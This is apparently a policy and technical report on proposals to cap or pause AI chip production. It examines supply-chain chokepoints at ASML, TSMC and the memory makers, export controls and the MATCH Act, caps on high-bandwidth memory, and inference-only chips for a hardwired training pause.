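|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slowing Moore’s Law* | Chip research or factories | An international body | Open | Not addressed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Number of high-performance chips made | Producing countries, through quotas and licences | Open, with adjustable quotas | Registered and tracked |
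| Buterin | Computing power in operation | International action | One to two years | 90–99% of computing power unavailable, then restored |
| Krueger, January 2026 | Advanced AI chip production and data centres | Governments, by agreement | Open | Not a focus |
| Harpaz | Production and sale of accelerators for training clusters | Governments, through export controls and agreements with manufacturers | Until strict safety conditions are met | Keep running |
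| Krueger, spring 2026 | The whole advanced chip supply chain | Governments, ideally led by the United States and China | Intended to last | Bought back and removed |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training, and optionally yearly chip output | A coalition led by the United States and China | Potentially decades | Moved to declared sites and monitored |
| Hardwired pause | Training-capable chips | Governments | Perhaps ten years | Phased out |
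| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Share of computing power used to improve models | US government | About a year if the United States acts alone | Remain in use |
| Leahy and Alfour | Superintelligence, with regulation of computing power | Countries that join an agreement | Open | Monitored |

Only a few of these proposals would reliably stop the stock of AI chips from growing. Harpaz's moratorium would do so if it covered all accelerators, and Krueger's second proposal would reduce the stock. A quota or the cap in MIRI's draft could work, but only if governments set it far below current output. Nobody has proposed a specific number for either.

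### Political reception

US politicians have argued about data centres, which are more visible to voters than chip factories. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on their construction. Representative Liccardo, a Democrat, rejected the idea in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026), writing that no amount of regulation would stop AI development and that slower innovation would let China write the rules. Harpaz addressed the same objection from David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who had warned that China would win if the United States imposed unnecessary regulation on itself. The objection about China is strongest against a restriction that applies only in the United States. An agreement that also limited Chinese output would avoid it, if China accepted the agreement.

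Support for some form of slowdown has grown inside the industry. In mid-2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. The request, as the AI Futures Project quotes it, covers technical and governance tools in general and does not mention limits on chip production.

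MIRI acknowledged in 2025 that governments were not ready for its treaty. It suggested that they start with transparency and other confidence-building measures, then adopt the more burdensome restrictions as political support grows. That could take years, and if chip production kept growing, any later cap would start from a larger stock of chips.

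## How many companies would have to comply?

TSMC alone could halt most of the world's AI chip production within a few months. It fabricates around 90% of the advanced processor dies in AI chips, according to If Anyone Builds It, and it dominates the packaging of frontier accelerators. A deep cap that lasted for years would require other companies to comply too, because TSMC's customers would try to take their orders elsewhere.

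### Market shares and substitutes

Nobody has ever had to replace one of the companies in this table, so the times in the last column are rough judgements.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Runners-up | Time to replace the main supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | None | Many years, perhaps a decade |
| EUV optics | Zeiss, effectively 100% | None | Many years, perhaps a decade |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, about 90% for AI chips | Samsung, Intel | One to two years to move a chip design, longer to match TSMC's volume |
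| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, nearly 100% together | None at comparable scale | One to three years for two of them to replace the third |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, a large majority | ASE, Amkor, Intel | One to three years |
| Chip design | Nvidia, 65.5% of the computing power sold in late 2025 | Google (22%), AMD and Amazon (about 5% each) | Months to two years |

An EUV machine is the hardest of these products to copy. It contains more than 100,000 parts, according to Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China*. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) describes a network of thousands of suppliers in dozens of countries. The optics come from Zeiss in Germany, and PauseAI thinks it likely that no other company could produce them. ASML has owned about a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics business since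 2016. An ASML division in San Diego builds the light source.

A competitor could reproduce the network gradually. The Centre for European Reform (2024) pointed out that Chinese companies could start by buying parts directly from ASML's suppliers, and that US officials had therefore begun to look at Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf. If a government restricted ASML but let Zeiss sell to anyone, a substitute would be easier to build.

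Fabrication has more alternatives, since Samsung and Intel also run leading-edge fabs, but switching to them is slow. A chip designed for TSMC's process needs extensive changes before another company can make it, and engineers at the new fab then have to bring the yield up to an acceptable level. As of late 2025, most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, and *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that only two or three plants supported it. Inspectors would have few buildings to watch, though the number will grow as designers adopt newer processes.

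SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would all have to comply with a cap on memory production. If only SK Hynix, the largest producer, cut its output, the other two would have a strong incentive to expand theirs.

If Nvidia alone stopped selling AI chips, the effect would be smaller than its market share suggests. Google, AMD and Amazon also design accelerators and depend mainly on TSMC to make them, so TSMC could sell them the capacity Nvidia had been using. Some customers would struggle to adapt their software to other chips, but total output might recover within a year or two.

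### The smallest set that would work

The number of companies that would have to comply depends on how low governments set the cap. Suppose chipmakers produce the equivalent of 35 million H100s in 2026, as projected earlier, and 90% of this computing power comes from TSMC. The other manufacturers then produce 3.5 million. To halve world output, governments could limit TSMC to 14 million and leave the other manufacturers unrestricted, at least until they expanded.

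A cap low enough to stop the stock from growing in the long run, about 9 million chips a year, is harder to meet. Even if TSMC stopped making AI chips, the remaining fabs would exceed the cap if they tripled their production to 10.5 million a year. Tripling within a few years seems possible, because TSMC's customers would be looking for a new manufacturer and willing to pay almost any price.

ASML could slow that expansion by refusing to sell EUV machines to companies outside the cap. TSMC and ASML are therefore probably the smallest group that could hold a moderate cap for several years. A full halt would also require Samsung and Intel, which already own EUV machines and could switch them from other products to AI chips, and the Chinese fabs that make AI chips without EUV. The three memory makers could provide another way to enforce a cap, since nearly all current accelerators need their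 memory.

*How to Catch a GPU* similarly argues that governments could halt production of new chips in the worst case, because only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, memory producers and EUV suppliers exist. It assesses only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial obstacles or disputes over sovereignty, which are the harder part of the problem.

### How quickly each company's refusal would cut output

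A leading-edge wafer spends roughly three months or more in the fab. If TSMC stopped putting new wafers for AI chips into production, it would continue to deliver accelerators from unfinished wafers for about that long. A halt to packaging would cut deliveries sooner, but finished dies and memory stacks would pile up. TSMC could package these into accelerators soon after the restriction ended, unless governments had also stopped fabrication or taken control of the unpackaged dies.

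A halt to ASML's sales would take much longer to reduce chip supply. Fabs need months to install and test a new EUV machine before it can produce chips for sale, so an export ban would have little effect on supply in its first year. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85.

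ASML has sold dozens of EUV machines a year since about 2019, so probably 300 or more are in service. If so, another 85 would add less than 30%, while the computing power of AI chips sold is growing about 150% a year. Most of that growth must therefore come from other sources, such as better chip designs and fabs giving AI chips a larger share of their wafers. Both could continue for some time even if ASML sold no more machines. An export ban would cap total leading-edge production, but AI chips could take a growing share of it at the expense of chips for phones and laptops.

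Chipmakers can also increase the output of machines they already own. ASML earned €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines in the third quarter of 2026, about €400 million more than it had forecast, and *Tom's Hardware* attributes the difference largely to demand for productivity upgrades. A ban that covered only new machines would make these upgrades more valuable. To keep capacity from growing, governments would have to stop the upgrades too.

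An embargo would affect memory as well as processors. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in that quarter, and they use EUV machines to make some of the memory chips in AI accelerators. ASML expected its equipment sales to memory makers to rise by about 75% over the year. If an embargo blocked those sales, memory supply might limit accelerator output before processor supply did.

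### Control over machines already sold

ASML has some power over installed machines because its customers rely on it for spare parts, software and engineers. If it withdrew these, the machines would gradually fail, though it is unclear how quickly. *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if*, a forum post that favours using this leverage, predicts that existing machines would keep running "for a while" but leaves open how much maintenance they need from ASML. Fabs could also stockpile parts if they expected a ban, and strip some machines to repair others.

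The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would prohibit servicing advanced machines at Chinese chipmakers as well as selling them, which suggests that its sponsors think servicing matters.

Switching the machines off remotely would be faster. *PauseAI* says that EUV machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan, and concludes that in some important ways the pause button already exists. ASML's public statements support the weaker claim that it can track the machines remotely. In July 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied it and said it could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry, as Casteels reports.

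ASML receives telemetry from its machines, but that doesn't prove it can disable them against the owner's wishes, or that an owner couldn't disconnect a machine first. Even a working kill switch would be a crude way to enforce a cap on AI chips, because the same machine may print AI processors one week and phone processors the next. It would be more useful as a threat against a fab that had broken an agreement.

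### Which governments have legal power over the companies

Each company is subject first to its own government's rules. The United States can regulate Nvidia, Micron and Intel, Taiwan can regulate TSMC, South Korea can regulate SK Hynix and Samsung, and Germany can regulate Zeiss. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, because export control is a national power under EU law.

The Netherlands has used this power several times, always under American pressure. US officials began lobbying the Dutch government in 2018 over ASML's sales to China, according to the Institute for European Policymaking's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*. In 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, the Netherlands withdrew the licence for EUV exports to China. It restricted exports of more equipment in 2023. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, maintains that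 the Dutch government itself decides what the company may sell to China.

The US government also has power over foreign factories through its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets it control products made abroad that rely on American technology or software. That covers most advanced chips, because fabs use American equipment and designers use American software. In 2020 the US used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

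A production cap would need more than this rule, which controls who may receive a product, not how many a factory makes. The rule also applies to shipments to foreign buyers, whereas most AI chips end up in the United States. To limit those chips, the US government would need domestic powers over Nvidia and the other designers, or it could ration the American machines, parts and software that TSMC needs. Taiwan could limit them more simply by giving TSMC a quota.

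The MATCH Act would extend American power over ASML. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to bring their export controls into line with American ones. If they failed, the US government would have to apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to any machine with even one American component or piece of software. Casteels notes that the rule would then cover nearly everything ASML builds, but is unsure whether the US would apply it.

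European governments have resisted the bill. In May 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected to its "extraterritorial" nature, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The dispute was still open in November, when Reiners (2026) wrote in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that ASML could face renewed American pressure. At a meeting with the US trade representative on 30 November, EU trade chief Maroš Šefčovič said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". France's trade minister said the EU would respond if the law harmed European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*.

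That argument concerns only sales to China, which made up 23% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A worldwide cap would also restrict sales to Taiwan and South Korea, which provided 63%. The Dutch government would presumably resist an American order to impose such a cap much more strongly. But its objections to the MATCH Act are mostly about being forced, so it might accept a cap it had helped negotiate.

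### Could Europe slow AI by itself?

Some writers want Europe to stop ASML's exports without waiting for the United States. A 2026 opinion article carried by Formosa Deportiva assumes that an international agreement is unlikely, because no country wants to be at the mercy of whoever wins the AI race. A slowdown would then have to come from a single actor that controls a chokepoint and has a reason to close it. The article calls on the EU to ban all ASML exports, and argues that the resulting chip shortage would give legislators time to update the law and societies time to debate what they want from AI.

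The article also argues that a ban would serve Europe's own interests. In the best case, parts of the chip industry would move to Europe and come under its regulators. The article considers it more likely that the US would retaliate by blocking ASML's American suppliers. It claims that Europe would still benefit, because Europe would stop falling behind in AI models and computing power. It urges Europe to act soon, since ASML's lead may shrink as China and the US try to copy its technology. *Europe 2031*, a scenario by AI researchers and industry experts, contains a similar warning. In it, the EU eventually offers access to ASML in exchange for American AI, but by then ASML's position has weakened.

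Existing fabs would keep making chips, so a ban would work more slowly than the article claims. This also weakens its claim about Europe's interests, because American companies buy most AI chips and would probably continue to do so during a shortage. Europe could fall further behind for several years, though more slowly than without a ban.

The EU also lacks the legal power that the article assumes. The Netherlands would have to stop ASML's exports, and Germany would have to stop Zeiss from supplying a replacement. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel think Europe has some leverage because the US depends on Dutch cooperation. Casteels replies that this treats the Netherlands as if it were Europe, and that the Netherlands needs American markets and components more than the US needs Dutch consent. In 2025, less than 1% of ASML's revenue of more than €32 billion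 came from Europe.

The most obvious way for the US to retaliate against a ban on EUV exports is to cut off the light source from San Diego, but ASML could then build no EUV machines at all. That would hurt ASML and the Netherlands, but it would also help bring about the slowdown that supporters of the ban want. The US would do better to threaten something Europe needs, such as access to American AI models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States, and Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks. A longer suspension that included cloud services would put heavy pressure on European companies, and through them on their governments.

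The US could also pay for its own EUV industry, starting with the engineers in San Diego. This would take many years, and an American manufacturer would still need optics as good as Zeiss's. But a training pause might last ten years, and a unilateral ban would give both the US and China a strong reason to make the investment. Discussing existing controls, Fouquet argues that restrictions that go too far create desperation and push Chinese companies to develop competing machines sooner.

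Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten made a narrower proposal in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*, which would let ASML sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, Van Gerven (2026) shared their concerns but argued that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI. The proposal would also do little to cap total output unless it excluded TSMC, because a company barred from buying the machines could still order chips from TSMC.

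Europeans have also discussed restricting lithography exports for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In October 2025 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested limiting exports of ASML's older DUV machines as a possible response to Chinese controls on rare earths, according to Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*. A government that restricts ASML's sales to gain leverage in a trade dispute will want to resume them once it gets what it asked for, so its aims are quite different from those of a long pause.

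A unilateral European ban would probably slow the growth of chip production after a year or two, if the Netherlands could withstand the pressure for that long, but it is a poor substitute for a cap at TSMC. Threatening a ban could help bring the US and other governments into negotiations, though nothing in the Dutch record suggests that the Netherlands would make that threat.

### Would any of the companies act without an order?

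A company can legally decide to sell less, and a refusal by TSMC or ASML alone would have a large effect. Neither appears likely to refuse. ASML expects demand for its machines to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and some customers want to place orders for 2030. It is considering expanding beyond what it has already announced.

Fouquet's public statements also suggest that ASML would presumably obey an order but probably lobby against it. tportal's *Šef najvrjednije europske IT kompanije oštro* reports, from an interview he gave to Politico, that ASML joined Airbus, Siemens and other companies in May 2026 in warning the European Commission that the EU's AI Act could weaken European business. He said the law put up obstacles before Europe's AI industry had learned to walk. He accepts, however, that governments may restrict some technology for security reasons.

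A company that wanted to stop would also face practical problems. TSMC, for example, has long-term commitments with its customers, and its lawyers would have to justify breaking them. A government order usually gives a supplier a defence that a voluntary decision does not. Shareholders could replace the managers, and customers would pay competitors to expand.

Joint action by several companies would be even riskier. Competitors that agree to limit output are normally forming a cartel, whatever their motive. The memory makers Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices in the United States and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. Without an exemption from competition law, the memory makers' lawyers would advise them not to even discuss a voluntary cap.

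## Would capping high-bandwidth memory be enough?

A cap on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would reduce production of today's accelerators within about three months, but it probably would not remain effective through a ten-year pause by itself. Designers could put less HBM on each chip or switch to other kinds of memory. The cap would also make it harder to run existing models, slowing that work at least as much as training new ones, although most supporters of a pause want to restrict only training.

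Memory is an attractive target because it is the scarcest part of an accelerator. HBM has been the main limit on accelerator production since 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and all three major suppliers have effectively sold out. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its leading-edge processor wafers. These companies can get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they can get little more HBM that way because almost nobody else buys it. Parameter reports a forecast by the bank KeyBanc that the shortage could cut Nvidia's 2026 output of Rubin, its newest GPU, from 2 million to 1.5 million.

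### How HBM works

HBM consists of DRAM, the same basic type of memory that ordinary computers use. The manufacturer makes thousands of tiny vertical holes in each memory die and fills them with metal to form connections called through-silicon vias. It then stacks eight or twelve dies, usually bonded with small bumps of solder, on a base die that passes data between the stack and the processor. In the finished accelerator, a thin layer of silicon wiring links the stacks to the processor. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) explains that this wiring lets the stacks send data through many more channels at once than ordinary memory can, and with less power.

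AI models need this speed because the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory each time it writes a token. This sets an upper limit for a single user:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes (GB) of HBM and can read about 8,000 GB a second. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model released in December 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, the model fits on three B300s, which together can read 24,000 GB a second. Generating each token requires reading 37 GB, so one user can receive at most about 650 tokens a second. With memory a tenth as fast, the limit would be about 65, however fast the processors were.

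Actual speeds are lower because the chips must also read a stored record of the conversation and exchange results with one another. Providers raise total output by serving many users at once, since the processor can read a parameter once and use it for several users.

Training takes this sharing much further, because it processes a very large number of tokens together. The processor does thousands of calculations with each parameter it reads, so slow memory delays training less than it delays writing text. Training still needs a lot of memory to hold intermediate results and the planned adjustments to each parameter, but it depends more on the amount of memory and less on its speed.

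### From stacks to accelerators

A cap on HBM implies a cap on accelerators:

$$\text{accelerators per year} = \frac{\text{permitted stacks per year}}{\text{stacks per accelerator}}$$

Bulios, an investment site, cites an estimate from the bank UBS that demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will reach 19 billion gigabits in 2026. A 12-layer stack of the current type holds 36 GB, or 288 gigabits, so this would be about 66 million stacks. The B300 and Rubin both use eight stacks, so at that rate there would be enough for 8.2 million accelerators.

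Factory capacity suggests a higher figure. The table uses the wafer numbers in TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026) and assumes that each wafer holds about 500 memory dies, 70% of which end up in working 12-layer stacks.

| Company | HBM wafers per month | Stacks per year | Accelerators per year, at eight stacks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 150,000–200,000 | 53–70 million | 6.6–8.8 million |
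| Samsung | about 150,000 | 53 million | 6.6 million |
| Micron | about 100,000, expected by the end of 2026 | 35 million | 4.4 million |
| Total | 400,000–450,000 | 140–158 million | 18–20 million |

The two estimates differ by more than a factor of two, partly because capacity at the end of a year of rapid growth exceeds average output during that year. Press reports on capacity are also unreliable. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 50% HBM Capacity Surge in 2026, Spotlight on HBM4* (2025) gave Samsung's target for the end of 2026 as 250,000 wafers a month, far above the current figure. Governments would need the companies' production records to set a cap accurately.

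Suppose governments wanted to limit output to 9 million H100-equivalents a year, the level that would keep the stock of chips from growing in the long run. A B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, so they could allow 3.6 million B300s, which would need 29 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Even Micron, the smallest of the three producers, could make more than that at its planned capacity, so the cap would have to include it.

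The cap would take effect quickly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that accelerators are sold about eight weeks after HBM goes into them. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Even if all of that was HBM, it would equal only about a month of world production at the late-2025 rate. Accelerator sales would therefore fall about three months after memory deliveries stopped.

### Getting more chips from the permitted memory

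The same 29 million stacks would allow much more computing power if Nvidia used them for Rubin instead of the B300. According to Nvidia's announced specifications, a Rubin has the same 288 GB of memory as a B300 but the computing power of about eight H100s. The cap would then allow 29 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what governments intended. Governments would have to lower the cap whenever processors improved, or limit the processors as well.

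Designers could also use fewer stacks per chip. The H100 has only 80 GB of HBM in five stacks, and developers have trained many large models on it. If a new accelerator used four stacks instead of eight, Nvidia could make twice as many from the same supply of HBM. Each would hold less of a model, so developers would have to spread a training run over more chips and lose some time to communication between them.

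If governments capped the number of memory dies or gigabytes, manufacturers could build shorter stacks. The dies in 29 million 12-layer stacks would make 43 million 8-layer stacks, enough for 50% more accelerators. TrendForce (2026) describes the number of layers as a choice between more memory per GPU and more GPUs. Manufacturers are already moving toward shorter stacks because of the shortage. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), Samsung and SK Hynix plan to ship more 8-layer stacks to Nvidia, and SK Hynix told investors that shorter stacks let it make more units from the same capacity.

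A limit on the number of stacks would have the opposite effect, because manufacturers would make each stack as tall as possible. Governments could avoid both problems by limiting both total gigabytes and the number of accelerators, but then the memory cap would not be enough on its own.

### Freezing the technology instead

A hardware freeze on memory would stop companies from improving each stack. The main generations differ as follows, with bandwidth in terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) per second.

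| Generation | Connections to the processor | Bandwidth per stack | Capacity with 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 0.8 TB/s | 24 GB |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 1.2 TB/s | 36 GB |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 2.0–3.3 TB/s | 36 GB |
| HBM4E, planned for 2027 | 2,048 | 3.6–4.1 TB/s | 48 GB |

HBM4 greatly increased bandwidth, mainly by doubling the number of connections (MarketsandMarkets, *AI Memory Chip Market*). The standard specifies about 2 TB/s per stack, but Micron advertises more than 2.8 TB/s, and Samsung's version reaches 3.3 TB/s, according to Silicon Wire's *The HBM4 Race*. The HBM4E bandwidth in the table is calculated from the connection speeds TrendForce expects if the technology enters production on schedule.

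The effect of a freeze depends on when it starts. A freeze at HBM3E would have kept Rubin's memory speed close to the B300's, but with HBM4 Rubin can read memory two to three times as fast. A freeze at the start of 2027 would be too late to prevent this, since HBM4 is already in mass production, but it would block HBM4E, which offers roughly a quarter more bandwidth and a third more capacity than HBM4.

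Governments would also have to specify more than the memory generation. The HBM4 standard allows up to 64 GB per stack, so companies could nearly double today's capacity with denser dies and more layers, without moving to HBM4E. Stacks with more layers are easier to make with hybrid bonding, which makes the stack thinner by joining the metal contacts of neighbouring dies directly instead of with solder bumps. AI Frontiers expects the technique to be critical for future generations, so a freeze could ban it along with any increase in layers.

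The base die is improving too. Hardwareluxx's *Samsung soll Kunde von TSMC werden* reports that Nvidia wants its own version of HBM to use base dies that TSMC makes on a three-nanometre process. Even Samsung, which has its own logic factories, would have to order these dies from TSMC, its competitor. If this arrangement became standard, a restriction on TSMC could limit memory as well as processors.

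### Doing without HBM

Graphics cards use a cheaper kind of memory that sits on separate chips around the processor. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of it and reads about 1,800 GB a second. Twenty-one of these cards could hold DeepSeek-V3.2, and their combined bandwidth would exceed that of three B300s. But the 21 processors would have to exchange results at every step, and the cards lack the fast links that data-centre accelerators have. A designer could add such links to a new chip. In 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a data-centre processor that has 128 GB of graphics memory and is meant for reading long prompts.

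Mobile memory is slower than HBM but holds more and uses little power. Tom's Hardware reports that some inference hardware already relies on it, and that another company is trying to bond ordinary DRAM directly onto the processor, but that training-class accelerators still need HBM. TrendForce's *2Q26 HBM Market Dynamics and Forecast* (2026) also calls HBM irreplaceable in AI accelerators. Both judgements describe a market where designers can still buy HBM. A ten-year cap would give designers a strong reason to build the best training chip they could without it, and they would be helped by the fact that training needs less bandwidth than inference.

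Large on-chip memory is a less promising substitute. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* notes that it is extremely fast but takes up a lot of space. Cerebras's WSE-3, a single processor the size of a whole wafer, holds 44 GB, so DeepSeek-V3.2 would need 16 of them. TSMC could instead cut a similar wafer into enough dies for roughly 25 B300s, whose HBM would hold about 7,200 GB in total. A cap on memory alone would leave TSMC with spare wafers for chips like Cerebras's, but a cap on processors would severely restrict those chips.

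Developers can also design models that need less bandwidth. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses only some of its parameters for each token, which raises the limit on three B300s from 36 tokens a second to 650. Storing each parameter in half a byte would double that limit, usually with some loss of accuracy. These methods reduce the data the chip reads for each token more than the memory the model occupies, so they make slower memory more useful but still require a lot of it.

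To cover these alternatives, governments would have to define restricted chips by their computing power, whatever memory they use. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that inspectors could recognise current AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity, but acknowledges that designs will change. That test would miss an accelerator that uses graphics memory instead.

### What happened when the US restricted HBM sales to China

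In December 2024 the US government banned sales of HBM to China, including HBM made by foreign companies. According to AI Frontiers, officials had been signalling the ban for nine months, during which Huawei and the internet company Baidu stockpiled 6 million stacks from Samsung. The government then left a month between announcing the rules and enforcing them, and Chinese companies bought another 7 million. Epoch AI values the December shipments at about $1.4 billion, almost a fifth of its estimate for world HBM sales that quarter.

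Huawei could therefore keep making accelerators after the ban. Its Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, or 1.1 million if 30% failed after packaging. In early 2026 Huawei was still relying mainly on this stockpile. Production problems with its processors also limited its output, so it is unknown how many more chips it would have made without the controls.

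The constraint tightened as the stockpile shrank. AI Frontiers estimated, with great uncertainty, that Chinese memory could support about 600,000 H100-class accelerators in 2026, less than 2% of projected world output that year. Huawei has since launched a card with its own brand of HBM, but according to Tom's Hardware, no Chinese company could make HBM in volume as of November 2026. The controls appear to have tightly limited Huawei's growth, after a delay of more than a year.

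Chinese companies also found ways to import more HBM. The rules covered stacks sold separately but not those already attached to a processor, so several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung's stacks loosely to very simple chips, and the buyers removed the stacks on arrival. AI Frontiers reports that SemiAnalysis believes this trade has stopped. The US government later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, which comes with 141 GB of HBM.

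The controls did not reduce world production. Epoch AI estimates that HBM sales were $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024, $6.5 billion in the next quarter, and $7.9 billion in the one after that. American designers bought the memory that Chinese companies could no longer get. A production cap would avoid this problem, but buyers would still have a reason to stockpile if governments announced it in advance. Governments could reduce that incentive by applying the cap from the day of the announcement and counting stacks in storage against later allowances.

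### Effect on the memory shortage

HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same production lines, as S&P Global (2026) points out, so every wafer used for HBM leaves less memory for other computers. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will take up 22% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but provide only 9% of the memory. A wafer used for ordinary DRAM therefore yields about 2.9 times as many gigabytes as one used for HBM. Micron puts this ratio at about three for HBM3E, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*, and TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) gives a range of three to four. The HBM in one B300 takes the place of more than 800 GB of ordinary memory, enough for about 50 laptops with 16 GB each.

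If manufacturers switched all of their HBM wafers to ordinary DRAM, the supply of ordinary DRAM would rise by about 28%. Switching half would raise it by 14%. TrendForce expects HBM to take 30% of wafers in 2027, and a complete switch would then raise the supply by 43%.

Extra supply of this size would matter a great deal in the present market. DRAM revenue rose 59.5% in the second quarter of 2026 while shipments grew only modestly, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), so most of the increase came from higher prices. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes growing scarcity of memory for phones, laptops, game consoles and cars. A cap would help these buyers both by adding supply and by reducing demand, since companies would build fewer AI servers, which also use large amounts of ordinary memory.

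A cap on HBM would hurt memory makers less than the size of their HBM business suggests, because they could make ordinary memory instead. Since the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of server memory has earned more than a wafer of HBM, according to TrendForce. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that SK Hynix has already moved some capacity from HBM4 to ordinary memory. But ordinary memory prices would fall as supply grew, and the companies would then want to return to HBM. They could do so fairly quickly after a cap ended if they had kept their stacking equipment.

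## Could factories make chips that run AI models but cannot train them?

Factories can already make a chip that runs one AI model and cannot train another. Taalas, a startup in Toronto, has built one for a small language model. A chip that could run many models but not train any would be more useful, but it would be much harder to design because running and training a model use mostly the same arithmetic. A pause that relies on such chips could succeed only if one of these designs worked for the largest models in use.

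### The steps of the hardwired pause

Holliday described the plan to Nautilus as a template that governments could adapt. He and his co-authors consider a case where the United States and China both want to stop training, provided each can verify that the other has stopped. Governments would switch factories from chips that can train AI models to chips that can only run them. They would register and inspect the old chips until replacements arrived.

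In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of their article for Mint, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday would reinforce the ban with controls on lithography machines and refined rare earths. They would also allow "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

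Governments could also forbid training without changing any hardware, for example through the AI Futures Project's rule that companies spend all their computing power on inference. Inspectors would then have to tell training from inference at every large cluster throughout the pause. If governments stopped trusting the inspections, they could demand to see everything the chips were running or, as a last resort, switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* points out that switching them off would also end the economic benefits of inference. Inference-only chips would keep those benefits with much less reliance on such inspections.

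Inference-only chips would not help at first, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of manufacturing them as medium and estimates that it is one to four years away. Factories working at the 2026 rate would then need about 19 months to replace the 55 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026, assuming they could make inference-only chips of equal performance just as fast. Many old chips would therefore remain in use for roughly two and a half to five and a half years of a ten-year pause, and governments would have to depend on inspections during that time. Fithian accepts that governments would need a plan for this period. He argues that a frontier training run occupies so many chips for so long that a developer could hardly disguise it as other work.

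Governments would also have to decide when to close the old production lines. If they closed them immediately, as Holliday's description suggests, the world would get no new AI chips until the replacements were ready. If they waited two years, factories producing at the 2026 rate would add 70 million training-capable H100-equivalents, more than doubling the stock. Halting training would relieve some of the shortage. About half of the demand for AI computing comes from training new models, according to UBS's *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade*, so companies could roughly double their inference with the chips they have. If demand for inference grew 2.5-fold a year, the doubling would cover about nine months of growth.

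### What training needs that inference does not

A language model is a long series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives, $x$, by a matrix of parameters, or weights, $W$:

$$y = Wx$$

To run the model, chips carry out these multiplications from the first layer to the last, which is called the forward pass. Training begins with the same forward pass. The training program then compares the model's output with the correct text, calculates an error $L$, and works backward through the layers to find out how much each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass requires two more multiplications per layer:

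$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,x^{T} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{T}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

One multiplication shows how the error would change if each weight changed. The other passes the error back to the previous layer. Finally, the program adjusts every weight by a small amount, set by the step size $\eta$, in the direction that reduces the error:

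$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

A frontier training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

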